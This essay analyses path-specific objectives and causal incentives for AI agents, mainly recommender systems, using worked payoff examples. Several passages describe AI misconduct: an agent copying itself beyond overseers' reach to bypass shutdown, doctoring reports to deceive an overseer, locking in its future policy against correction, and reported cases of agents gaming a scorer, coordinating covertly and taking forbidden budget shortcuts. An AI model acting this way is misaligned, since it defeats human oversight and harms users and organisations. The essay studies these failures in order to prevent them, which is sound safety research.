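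Designers leave the path $A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R$, from the action through the unprotected state to the reward, open because the agent needs it to do its job. But the agent can use anything on that path as a means to reward. Farquhar and colleagues report that ordinary training leads their simulated recommender to attract predictable users to the platform and to make those users' tastes even more predictable. Protecting tastes removes the incentive to make users more predictable, but not the incentive to attract users who are already predictable.

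An invented example shows how this could go wrong. A site shows its home page to 100 visitors a day, half with steady tastes and half with varied ones. A balanced page gets a click from 70% of the steady visitors and 50% of the varied ones, which makes 60 clicks. A page tuned to steady tastes gets 80% and 30%, or 55 clicks. But the tuned page also puts off varied visitors, so 80 of the next day's 100 visitors have steady tastes. If the site returns to the balanced page that day, it gets 66 clicks instead of 60. Using the tuned page on the first day therefore gets 121 clicks over the two days, while using the balanced page on both gets 120. The agent therefore tunes the page and drives people away, although nobody's tastes have changed.

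Protecting loyalty as well would fix this. The objective would treat tomorrow's visitors as evenly split whatever the agent did, so the tuned page would score 115 and the balanced page 120. But the agent would then get no credit for bringing people back by serving them well. If the designer knows how much a lost visitor matters, adding a penalty for lost visitors to the reward is simpler.

Resources are harder to protect, because an agent needs some of them for almost any task. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites a theorem by Turner and colleagues that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Money, computing power and access to other systems all help an agent keep its options open, and they are just as useful to an agent that gets no credit for changing anyone's tastes.

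Clark's paper on the human power to override an agent distinguishes how likely people are to intervene from whether their intervention would work. A designer could protect one and forget the other. Suppose the designer protects the overseers' decision, and under the default they stop the agent 10% of the time. Completing the task gives the agent 100 units of utility, and it can give up 5 units to set up a copy of itself that nobody can reach. The copy raises its expected utility from 90 to 95. The agent has no incentive to influence the decision, but it has an incentive to make the decision irrelevant along the path $A \to \text{copy} \to U$, which Clark calls "bypass".

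Causal indifference already discourages an agent from creating helpers that nobody can shut down. It would also remove the agent's gain from making copies of itself if the designer's definition of shutdown includes those copies. MONA removes the incentive to gather resources that are useful only at later steps, unless the overseer approves of gathering them. The designer then depends on the overseer to recognize what the resources are for.

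### Channels missing from the diagram

A designer can cut only the paths included in the causal diagram. Suppose a recommender's designer cuts the path through users' moods but doesn't consider their sleep. Late-night notifications leave people tired, and tired people click more, so the path $A \to \text{tiredness} \to R$ remains open.

Whether the agent gains from tiring users depends on how the designer computes the score. In a simulator with no variable for sleep, tiring users adds nothing to the score. If training uses real clicks with a correction for mood, the extra clicks from tired users still count. Cutting one path can also lead the agent to use another. If agitating users scored 10, tiring them scored 8 and serving them well scored 6, an agent that lost the credit for agitation would start tiring users with notifications at night.

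Recent evidence suggests that AI agents find routes their designers left out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked for days on ways to make the scorer of a security test accept cheats. They coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. A diagram based on the test's intended design would have had no arrows between the agents or from an agent to the workings of the scorer. A designer who relies on a diagram has to expect agents to search for gaps in it like this, although the incident wasn't a test of path-specific objectives.

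In a more controlled study, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), researchers gave ten language models seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a planted shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

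Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. The models usually tried the official route first. This matters for path-specific objectives because cutting a path can leave an agent without any good permitted way to score. Providing one may help. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the official route was again blocked, and giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

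A designer can add each new channel to the diagram and cut it only after somebody has noticed it. In principle, designers might find the missing arrows by examining what the agent has learned. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent able to reach its goals under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. But Carey adds that real systems aren't that general, and that whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it.

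The designer could also keep only the paths they can vouch for and cut everything else. An agent scored this way would get no credit for a good strategy that nobody had thought of. The designer would also have to compute the score from the model or from an overseer's judgement, because real rewards will reflect the unlisted paths too.

### When honest and dishonest influence share a variable

Sometimes the designer has included the right variable in the causal diagram, but both good and bad influence pass through it. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent must rely on their beliefs about its behaviour. The agent can make those beliefs more favourable by behaving well or by misleading the overseer.

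Clark sets this out in a diagram. The agent's policy $\Pi$ determines its conduct $C$, the overseer forms an observation $O$ of that conduct, and the observation leads to a decision $D$ about whether to intervene, which affects the agent's utility $U$:

$$\Pi \to C \to O \to D \to U,\qquad \Pi \to U,\qquad\text{and possibly}\qquad \Pi \to O.$$

The direct arrow from $\Pi$ to $O$ represents influence on the overseer's view that doesn't go through real conduct. The usual graphical test can't distinguish an honest agent from a manipulative one, since both influence the decision through $O$ and the diagram admits a control incentive on $O$ for both. Clark calls it "trust" when overseers hold back because they have an accurate view of the agent and could still intervene, and "capture" when they hold back because the agent has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate.

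To compare different cuts, suppose an agent maintains some software. Its overseer will renew the project if she believes the work was careful, and renewal raises the agent's utility by 10. Working carefully lowers its utility by 4. Doctoring the report lowers it by 1 and always convinces her. For cuts that require a default, the default is careful work with an accurate report.

| Plan | No cut | Her belief protected | Only $\Pi \to O$ cut |
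|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, accurate report | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Careless work, accurate report | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Careless work, doctored report | 9 | 9 | −1 |

With no cut, the agent does careless work and doctors the report. If the designer protects the overseer's whole belief, the agent has no reason to mislead her, but it also has no reason to do careful work, because she will renew the project whatever it does. A default of careless work would lower every score in that column by 10 without changing their order. Cutting only the direct arrow gives the result the designer wants, so splitting the agent's influence in two helps.

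Clark offers two ways to check which kind of influence an agent is using. The first is to hold the overseer's observation truthful and see whether the agent's best score falls. Here it falls from 9 to 6, so the agent was relying on deception. The second is to cut the path through conduct and see whether the agent still gains by changing what the overseer observes. The two checks can give different results. If doctoring the report lowered the score by 5, the agent's best plan would be careful work with an accurate report, and holding the observation truthful would change nothing. But if we cut the path through conduct and use careless work as the default, a doctored report scores 5 and an accurate one scores 0, so the second check finds an incentive to deceive that the agent would never have acted on.

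The split also has to match the real situation. Clark concedes that the diagram assumes the direct channel and doesn't show that a particular agent has one or would benefit from using it. Conduct can also be misleading, for example if the agent works carefully only in the files the overseer is likely to open. When an agent's work is too difficult for its overseers to judge, they can't have the accurate view that trust requires.

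The split is hardest to make for an assistant whose whole job is to tell people things. All its actions are statements, so the designer would have to separate the true ones from the false ones, and often doesn't know which are which. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* also tests another method, called shielding, which checks for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe reference policy. With shielding, the agent still gets credit for informing people, but somebody has to build a monitor that recognises deception.

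Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare may not stop an agent from manipulating its overseers, because there are so few of them. Clark assumes, as a rough order of magnitude, that 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people have some power over advanced AI, or about 2.5 in a million. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a loss only to the people manipulated, then manipulating all the overseers reduces the total by at most that fraction. That loss would deter the agent only from manipulation that gained even less.

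That calculation equates the most the goal can achieve with the population's total welfare, and it assumes the agent sees no value in being corrected. It doesn't apply to theories on which everyone is worse off when the people in charge have lost effective control. Clark concludes that an objective has to value the overseers' informed control for its own sake, and mentions path-specific objectives as a way to build that in.

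### Profiting from changes the agent did not aim for

No cut removes the path $Z_t \to A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R$, because the protected variable's present value is already set when the agent acts. The agent can still respond to whatever state it finds, as the barging agent did when it took the short way after an accident.

The same thing happens when someone else causes the change. Suppose a rival's app leaves people agitated before they open ours. In the two-post example, an agitated user gives an inflammatory post 9 clicks and a calm post 6. Our recommender therefore shows the inflammatory post if the baseline treats the user as still agitated. It had no incentive to agitate anyone, but it gains clicks by showing inflammatory posts to people who are already agitated. A company could even run an ordinary notification system that upsets people alongside a path-specific recommender that benefits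 from it, and truthfully advertise that the recommender has no incentive to change their moods. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the same protection to every system the company runs.

An agent that earns more reward by responding to people's moods also has an incentive to monitor people more closely, because better data about their moods improves its later choices. The incentive runs along the path $A_t \to \text{data about mood} \to A_{t+1} \to R$. Limits on what the system may collect would reduce this incentive, but the system would then serve people somewhat less well.

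The most direct remedy is to hide the protected variable from the agent, but this prevents helpful responses as well as exploitative ones. A recommender that can't tell when someone is upset can't respond by offering them something comforting. The agent may also infer the hidden variable from something else, as the grade predictor could infer race from high school. Carey describes fairness research that restricts how a sensitive attribute may affect a decision along particular causal pathways. A designer could similarly let mood affect whether the system offers help but not which advertisements it shows. This works only if the two decisions are separate and the user's response to one doesn't reveal their mood to the part of the system that makes the other.

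### How small changes accumulate

A baseline that restarts from the protected variable's current value at each decision includes the agent's past influence:

$$A_t \to Z_{t+1} \to \text{baseline for } A_{t+1}.$$

No single score gives the agent credit for moving the variable, but the movements can add up and change what it does later.

Suppose a user's taste for outrage is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the designer scores each day's post with $x$ held at its current value. An ordinary news post gets $5.5+x$ clicks, and an inflammatory post gets $4+5x$. The user starts at $x=0$, so the agent shows the news post. But each news post raises $x$ by 0.05 as a side effect. On the eighth day $x$ is 0.35 and the news post still gets more clicks, 5.85 to 5.75. On the ninth day $x$ is 0.40 and the inflammatory post gets more, 6.0 to 5.9. The agent never had an incentive to bring the user to that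 point, but it will now show inflammatory posts as long as $x$ stays that high.

Holding $x$ at its original value permanently would prevent the switch, but with the usual drawback of ignoring independent changes in taste. The designer could instead simulate what the user's taste would be if the system had followed the default since the first day. This would account for independent changes, but the simulated history gets longer every day, and the simulation's errors can grow as it does. A penalty on total drift would limit the accumulation directly, but it would also give the agent an incentive to undo changes in taste that it didn't cause.

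Letting the comparison world run separately has its own difficulties. Farquhar and colleagues tested context swapping, an earlier method by Krueger and colleagues that moves each recommender in a population to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't immediately benefit from users it has shaped. The method works poorly over many steps, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to the copies drifting apart instead of restarting from the state in which each new decision is made. Recommenders also eventually return to the same copies, so the incentive to shape users is weaker but still there. In the simulation, users' tastes drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but more later because the recommenders had become more accurate.

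### Why an earlier self may bind a later one

A baseline that changes over time can also put an agent in conflict with its own future decisions. Taylor raised this worry about updating the chance of a button press as evidence comes in, in a comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. Taylor wrote that the scheme isn't "reflectively stable", meaning that the agent may prefer to turn itself into a different agent.

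Suppose the agent estimates a 0.1 chance that somebody will press the button. Tomorrow it can either make paperclips, worth 10 if nobody presses the button, or prepare for shutdown, worth 10 if somebody does. Today's work will annoy people, so by tomorrow the agent will have evidence that the chance is 0.9, and it will prepare. Under today's estimate, preparing has an expected value of 1 and making paperclips has an expected value of 9. Today's agent would therefore give up anything less than 8 to rewrite itself so that it ignores the evidence. This would be a mistake, because the expected value of preparing is actually 9.

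The 2022 objective takes the agent's later policy as given, so it doesn't cover self-modification. But if an action can change a setting that controls later behaviour, the path $A_t \to \text{setting} \to A_{t+1} \to R$ is open, and a similar conflict can arise. Suppose that following a channel makes users excited the next day. Mood is protected, and under the default the user wouldn't follow the channel, so today's score treats the user as bored throughout. Tomorrow the agent will take into account that the user follows the channel, expect excitement and choose a lively post. That post gets 8 clicks from an excited user and 2 from a bored one, while a quiet post gets 5 from either. Today's score therefore counts the lively post as a loss of 3 clicks, and the agent can raise that score by locking itself into quiet posts now, even though the lock would actually reduce clicks by 3.

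The gridworld agents that planned around changes to their reward function had a similar reason to resist correction. The designer could treat the agent's future policy as another protected variable, but then the agent would get no credit for useful changes such as fixing a fault in its own code. Using one baseline for all time removes the conflict but brings back the problem of outdated values. With MONA, the agent gains nothing by controlling its later self unless the overseer approves. This is probably the cleanest available remedy, though it again relies on the overseer's foresight.

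### A trained system may have learned another goal

All these results describe an agent that is optimal for a stated score. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, whether a learned system recognises and acts on a modelled incentive is a separate empirical question. A system might miss an incentive that the diagram contains, or have learned a goal that the diagram leaves out.

A recommender trained on the path-specific score might instead learn to seek clicks, a goal we can call $V$. The designer changed only the score, so the path $A \to Z \to V$ is intact and the recommender can still get more clicks by agitating people. Training can't distinguish the two goals when they favour the same post, but it can in the two-post example, where seeking clicks favours the inflammatory post and the path-specific score favours the calm one. The designer should therefore include many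 training cases in which the goals favour different posts. However, these are the cases in which manipulation works, so training on them means exposing real people to it or trusting a simulator.

Indifference also does little to correct existing habits. If a system already has a habit of upsetting people that doesn't affect its path-specific score, training on that score doesn't discourage the habit. MONA did remove camera-blocking from an agent that already did it, but in that gridworld the habit lowered the score. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment can spread into broader misbehaviour, so such habits may come from training that the designer of the new objective never saw.

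Carey's chapter on limitations explains why it is hard to check a trained system against the diagram. Behaviour may depend on how strong an incentive is, which the graph doesn't show. Measuring that strength requires the same cross-world comparisons that make the objective hard to estimate. Carey noted in 2024 that most leading AI systems didn't use causal models, so a designer couldn't simply find the agent's model of manipulation and delete an arrow. Carey suggests testing whether such systems contain causal models anyway, as researchers have done with programs that play chess and Othello, and looking for ways to extract them.

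An agent's behaviour can also show what it intends to influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends to influence something if it would be willing to act differently were that influence guaranteed anyway. Suppose an AI sales assistant tells customers that only two items are left. If it stops saying so to customers who are already in a hurry, it was probably saying so to make people hurry. An experimenter can run this test without knowing what score the system was trained on.

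In a comparable check in their benchmark, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. The drop supports the view that models took shortcuts partly because they were useful, though the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Tests like these can only find motives that somebody thought to test for, and a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. The researchers found 11 runs in which a model clearly said that it might be in a test, but they could not count the runs in which a model suspected this without saying so.

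## Influence that continues without an incentive

Suppose a designer solves all of these problems. The diagram is complete, training works as intended, and the recommender in the two-post example has nothing to gain from its users' moods. It may still agitate them. To see how, raise one of the original payoffs, so that the inflammatory post gets 5.5 clicks from a calm user instead of 4:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
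|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 5 | 6 |
| Inflammatory post | 5.5 | 9 |

With the calm post as the default, the path-specific objective scores both posts as if the user stays calm. The inflammatory post now scores higher, 5.5 to 5, so the agent shows it and the user becomes agitated. The agent did not count the 3.5 extra clicks that agitation brings when it chose the post. But an ordinary agent would have chosen the same post, with scores of 9 to 5, so in this case the new objective makes no difference to users.

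Carey describes how this could happen on a video platform. A recommender that doesn't intend to change people's preferences may change them anyway if the persuasive videos are also the ones people would rather click on with their original preferences.

### Effects the agent would have produced anyway

One way to find out whether an influence was the reason for a choice is to take the influence away and see whether the choice still makes sense. Carey calls the resulting concept "subtractive intent". Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi^*$ in preference to a worse policy $\pi'$. Roughly, it has subtractive intent to influence $Z$ if $\pi^*$ would do no better than $\pi'$ once $Z$ took the value that $\pi'$ would have given it:

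$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

With the original payoffs, an inflammatory post gets 4 clicks from a user who stays calm, fewer than the calm post's 5, so an ordinary agent that shows the inflammatory post intends to agitate people. With the new payoffs, the inflammatory post gets 5.5 clicks from a user who stays calm. Even the ordinary agent then has no intent to agitate anyone, because it would show the post whether or not users became agitated. It still has a control incentive on mood, because it expects 9 clicks with the agitation and would get only 5.5 without it.

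Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, which Carey calls "additive", the agent intends to agitate the user only if it would be willing to show the calm post were the agitation guaranteed anyway. A calm post shown to an agitated user gets 6 clicks, well short of 9, so by this definition the agent has no intent to agitate under either set of payoffs. That result is odd for the original example, where the inflammatory post was worth showing only because it agitated people. It arises because post and mood interact. Subtractive intent handles this example better and is closer to the control incentive, which also starts from the optimal policy and removes an influence.

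### The impact incentive

A user who ends up agitated may not care whether the agent intended it. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the 2025 revision of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey and colleagues define a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects as well as influence that serves the agent's goal.

The definition, as Carey's thesis gives it, needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c>0$. There is an incentive to impact $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

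$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X_\pi(\varepsilon),\,X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big]>c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs. In other words, an agent can't be optimal without moving $X$ more than $c$ away from where the baseline policy would have left it. In the new example, let the distance between the two moods be 1 and let the baseline be the calm post. The only optimal choice under the path-specific objective is the inflammatory post, so there is an impact incentive on mood for any threshold below 1. With the original payoffs the optimal choice was the calm post, and there was no impact incentive relative to that baseline.

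A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision both to $X$ and to a utility node. Unlike in the test for a control incentive, the path to utility doesn't have to pass through $X$. If no path leads to $X$, no policy affects $X$. If no path leads to utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both paths exist, Carey constructs a model with the incentive by letting the decision be 0 or 1 and copying its value along both paths. The optimal decision is 1, which sets $X$ to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 leaves $X$ at 0.

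To apply this test to a path-specific objective, we need a diagram that contains two moods. One is the user's real mood, and the other is the mood they would have been in after the calm post, which the objective uses for scoring:

$$\text{post}\to\text{real mood},\qquad \text{post}\to\text{score},\qquad \text{baseline mood}\to\text{score}.$$

No path runs from the post through the real mood to the score, so the agent has no control incentive on the real mood. But the real mood and the score are both downstream of the post, so the diagram admits an impact incentive. The cut graph used in Proposition 1 is the right one for working out the agent's motives, but its only mood variable is one the post doesn't affect, so it leaves out the real mood of the person using the site.

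The impact test rules out very little. Any useful agent makes decisions that affect its utility, so one of the test's two conditions nearly always holds, and the result then depends only on whether the agent can affect $X$ at all.

The line between motive and side effect can also depend on where an analyst draws the agent's boundary. Carey gives an example from Paul Christiano involving Q-learning, which learns an estimate $q(s,d)$ of the reward that follows from taking action $d$ in state $s$. If the agent is the whole learning system and its goal is reward, then the next state lies on the path from action to reward and passes the test for a control incentive. If the agent is only the inner function that picks the action with the highest estimate, its goal depends on $s$ and $d$ alone, so its effect on the next state becomes a side effect. The machine is the same in both cases, and any harmful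 influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward. A company therefore shouldn't be able to turn manipulation into a side effect by redrawing its diagram. A path-specific objective changes what the system learns, by removing the gain through the protected variable from its estimates.

### What drifted in the simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues ran their recommender experiment in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, where each recommender is a small neural network. Whenever the system shows an article to a type of user, that type becomes slightly more interested in the topic, whether or not anybody clicks. The simulation assumes this effect, so users' preferences are unstable by design.

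Drift here is the cosine distance between the initial table of preferences and the current one. It is zero when the two tables have the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. The three path-specific baselines slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even under a recommender that learned nothing and picked articles at random.

The drift under the random recommender comes entirely from the rule about growing interest. Learning adds more drift, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same few topics. Ten random recommendations slightly increase interest in most of the ten topics, while ten accurate ones may all increase interest in the same topic. A path-specific objective does not remove this added drift, because the designers want accurate click predictions. It removes only the further drift that comes from favouring recommenders that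 have made their users more predictable.

The results for context swapping, which moves recommenders between copies of the environment, show why drift is a poor measure of incentives. Swapping weakened the incentive to shape users but eventually increased the drift, because it made the recommenders more accurate. Constantly changing environments make a network less likely to fit the quirks of any one of them. A designer who watched only the drift would have wrongly concluded at first that swapping worked, and later that it had made the incentive worse.

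The experiment also can't show how much of the drift was harmful. In the ice-cream test, Farquhar and colleagues could judge each agent by a barging penalty that the agent never saw. They had no equivalent measure here because they didn't know how users' preferences ought to develop.

### Side effects of doing the job well

A stable system, like the puzzle box, withstands random fumbling, but an agent that searches a catalogue for the most appealing post isn't choosing at random. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who, given their current view of the world, would be most interested in content that would radicalise them. They call effects like this "incentivised side-effects" and leave them to future work.

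Such effects could grow with the size of the catalogue, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that posts' direct appeal and how much they agitate people both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The most appealing of ten posts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in appeal, and so about 0.77 above the mean in agitation. For the most appealing of a thousand posts, the averages are 3.24 and 1.62. The agent has no incentive to agitate people in either case, but with the larger catalogue, the post it chooses is roughly twice as far above the mean in agitation. If the correlation were negative, a larger catalogue would make the agent's choices more soothing. Whether moods are stable under a recommender therefore depends partly on what people have posted.

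Armstrong and Gorman's post about the game with the mace, *counterfactual control incentives*, concerns the same kind of statistical dependence. Everitt agreed in the comments that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. But Everitt maintained that the concept of a control incentive still identifies the agent's instrumental goals, since controlling a variable can be a subgoal only if the diagram admits the incentive. Everitt and colleagues added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish these goals from side effects. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Holtman, in the same discussion, preferred to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive instead of removing it, since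 other paths may lead to the same behaviour.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Carey and colleagues had similarly warned that the lack of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Otherwise, an incentive to control the proxy could lead to the same decisions.

Everitt's reply fits the new two-post example better than it fits the mace. In the two-post example, the agent has a correct model and the inflammatory post is the better choice under the designer's rule, so more data wouldn't change the agent's choice. The mace problem comes from missing data, and a good experiment could correct it. Armstrong is right that users couldn't tell either failure from manipulation, but a designer has to deal with the two differently.

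Even when preferences are unstable, the objective does stop an agent from giving up clicks now to change a user's preferences and get more clicks later. A commenter on *counterfactual control incentives* describes an agent that could show posts about cats or pandas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cat post gets 5 clicks. The first panda post gets only 3, but it gives the user a taste for pandas, and each later panda post gets 7. Over three posts, pandas get 17 clicks and cats get 15. An ordinary agent that plans ahead shows pandas. An agent that scores posts as if the user's opinions won't change gives the first panda post 3 and a cat post 5, so it shows cats each time. The commenter describes this as under-investing in manipulation. The agent will still change people through posts it chooses for their direct appeal, and a long run of cat posts may well affect the user's opinions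 too.

### Are real preferences stable?

The simulation can't show whether real people's preferences are stable, because it assumes the answer. Real users might become more interested in what they see, or they might get bored with it. Carey wrote in 2024 that stability remained an open question for all of the thesis's examples, which include users' preferences. Ward and colleagues add that it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative. They think researchers may need to understand human agency better before they can tell whether a less manipulative algorithm has improved anything.

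Nobody observes preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues developed a way to estimate them from people's choices over time, and then to predict how a new recommender would shift them before anyone deploys it. Their model learns from the data how preferences change, whereas Krueger, Maharaj and Leike wrote a rule by hand. In simulation, where the researchers knew the users' true preferences, the estimated scores of different recommenders correlated strongly with the true scores and gave the same ranking.

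Real users' true preferences are not available to compare with the model's estimates, so Carroll and colleagues suggest checking how well the model predicts behaviour and treating success as a reason for some confidence. This check is weaker than the one in their simulation, because two models can predict the same clicks but infer different preferences. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A designer could avoid that assumption by measuring only shifts in behaviour, but could not then distinguish someone whose tastes have changed from someone who is choosing differently for another reason.

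A direct test of stability would need at least two groups of users, one with a path-specific recommender and one with the default that the designer chose as the baseline. It would be evidence of stability if the two groups' preferences developed in the same way. A third group with an ordinary recommender would show how much the incentive contributes. A reassuring result would apply only to the recommender and catalogue tested. In the simulation, preferences drifted faster as the recommenders became more accurate, so a successful trial of a weak system would be little evidence that a more accurate successor would also pass.

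### Charging for the change

When a variable isn't stable, the obvious remedy is an impact penalty. The designer measures how far the action moves the variable from its baseline value and subtracts a charge in proportion:

$$U-\lambda\,\delta(Z_a,Z_{\bar a}).$$

No other policy achieves as much expected utility as the resulting agent while keeping the variable closer to its baseline on average. If the two moods are a distance of 1 apart, an ordinary agent in the new example scores $9-\lambda$ for the inflammatory post and 5 for the calm one, so it shows the calm post when $\lambda$ is above 4.

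The penalty also gives the agent a new incentive to control the real mood. As Carey points out, the penalty depends on the protected variable and counts towards the agent's score, so a path now runs from the post through mood to the penalty. The agent gains by keeping mood near the baseline. Ward and colleagues worry that such a system would try to stop people from developing new interests, since these might change their preferences.

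Suppose a user takes up cooking without any prompting, and the designer has set the baseline at the user's original tastes. The recommender can carry on as usual, which gets 5 clicks, or show a series of cooking failures that puts the user off cooking, which gets 4.5. With no penalty, it carries on. With a penalty of 4.1, just enough to deter the inflammatory post, carrying on scores 0.9 and discouraging the user scores 4.5. The agent would sacrifice up to 4.1 clicks to return the user to their old tastes.

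A baseline that simulates the default policy helps, because a user who would have taken up cooking anyway also does so in the simulation. But the simulation has to match this particular user. If one person in ten takes up cooking on a whim and the designer compares everyone with the typical user, the agent is penalized for that tenth person and gains by discouraging them. To avoid this, the comparison has to use the same random inputs in both worlds, which brings back the problem of estimating cross-world quantities. The penalty also applies when a user discovers climbing through a recommended film, even if the user is delighted.

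Carey mentions that designers can avoid the estimation problem by comparing the distribution of preferences under the two policies instead of comparing each user with their own counterfactual self. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and designers can estimate both distributions by experiment. However, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the agent agitates half of the calm users and calms an equal number of agitated ones, the distribution stays the same and the agent receives no penalty, although it has changed many people's moods.

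Designers might also try to penalize only the changes that the agent causes and exempt those that people make for themselves. But influence on people mostly works through their own choices. If the penalty covers everything that follows from users' decisions, the agent gains by restricting users, but if it exempts all of that, the agent can avoid the penalty by persuading users to make the change. Measuring change at each step from the user's current state removes the motive to reverse old changes, but the agent then has no reason to repair damage it did earlier, and the penalty misses effects that take several steps to appear.

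Carroll and colleagues' penalty works differently, by adding scores based on users' baseline preferences to ordinary engagement. They tested it on both short-sighted and forward-planning recommenders, and the penalised systems kept users' preferences significantly closer to the baselines than the unpenalised ones did.

For the two posts, this means adding the path-specific score, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the ordinary score. With the original payoffs, the inflammatory post scores $9+4w$ and the calm post $5+5w$, so the agent shows the calm post if the weight is above 4. With the new payoffs, the scores are $9+5.5w$ and $5+5w$, so the agent shows the inflammatory post however large the weight is. This penalty counteracts the gain from changing people, and it gives the agent no incentive to hold them at the baseline, because the added term doesn't depend on their real mood. But it can't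 deter a side effect when the post that causes it is also the better choice at the baseline.

### Combining the two methods

A designer can keep the path-specific objective and add a charge for changes in the real mood. The inflammatory post then scores $5.5-\lambda$ against 5, so any charge above 0.5 deters it. The ordinary objective needed a charge above 4. The difference of 3.5 is exactly what agitation adds to the inflammatory post's clicks, which the path-specific objective has already left out. A charge of 1 gives these results:

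| Objective | Calm post | Inflammatory post | Post shown | Control incentive on mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 9 | Inflammatory | Yes |
| Path-specific | 5 | 5.5 | Inflammatory | No |
| Ordinary with charge | 5 | 8 | Inflammatory | Yes |
| Path-specific with charge | 5 | 4.5 | Calm | Yes |

Ward and colleagues point out that path-specific objectives do nothing about echo chambers and filter bubbles, and that combining these objectives with impact measures would bring back some of the bad incentives. The last row of the table shows one such incentive returning. With a charge of 0.1, the agent still shows the inflammatory post and scores 5.4, but it would score 5.5 if it could show that post and keep the user calm. It therefore has a control incentive on mood, as does an agent with any other charge above zero.

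The size of the charge does affect how many clicks the agent will give up to keep someone's tastes at the baseline. With a charge of 0.6, the combined agent would give up at most 0.6 clicks, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent with a charge of 4.1. In the cooking example, the combined agent still interferes, because discouraging the user scores 4.5 and carrying on scores 4.4. If discouraging the user got only 4 clicks, the ordinary agent would still interfere but the combined agent would not. So the combination seems better than a penalty alone, provided the designer keeps the charge close to the minimum, which requires knowing how much direct appeal the harmful posts have.

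Penalising the post itself, whatever the user's mood, may be better still. If the designer can recognise inflammatory posts, a penalty of 0.6 for showing one lowers its score to 4.9, below the calm post's 5, so the agent shows the calm post. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the user's real mood, the agent gains nothing by controlling that mood and loses nothing when something else makes the user angry. But somebody has to define which posts count as inflammatory, and the agent will favour any harmful post that the definition misses. A path-specific objective was supposed to reduce the need for this kind of ordinary reward design.

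Sometimes a designer wants the agent to hold a variable in place. Carey gives the example of users who drift towards political extremism because of politically motivated content creators, without the recommender aiming for it. A path-specific objective would let the drift continue. An impact penalty would work here because it creates a control incentive, which would give the recommender a reason to suppress the extremist content. Impact penalties suit cases where the designer can say clearly how the variable should behave. Carey recommends the path-specific objective where the worry is deliberate manipulation and users should be free to find new interests.
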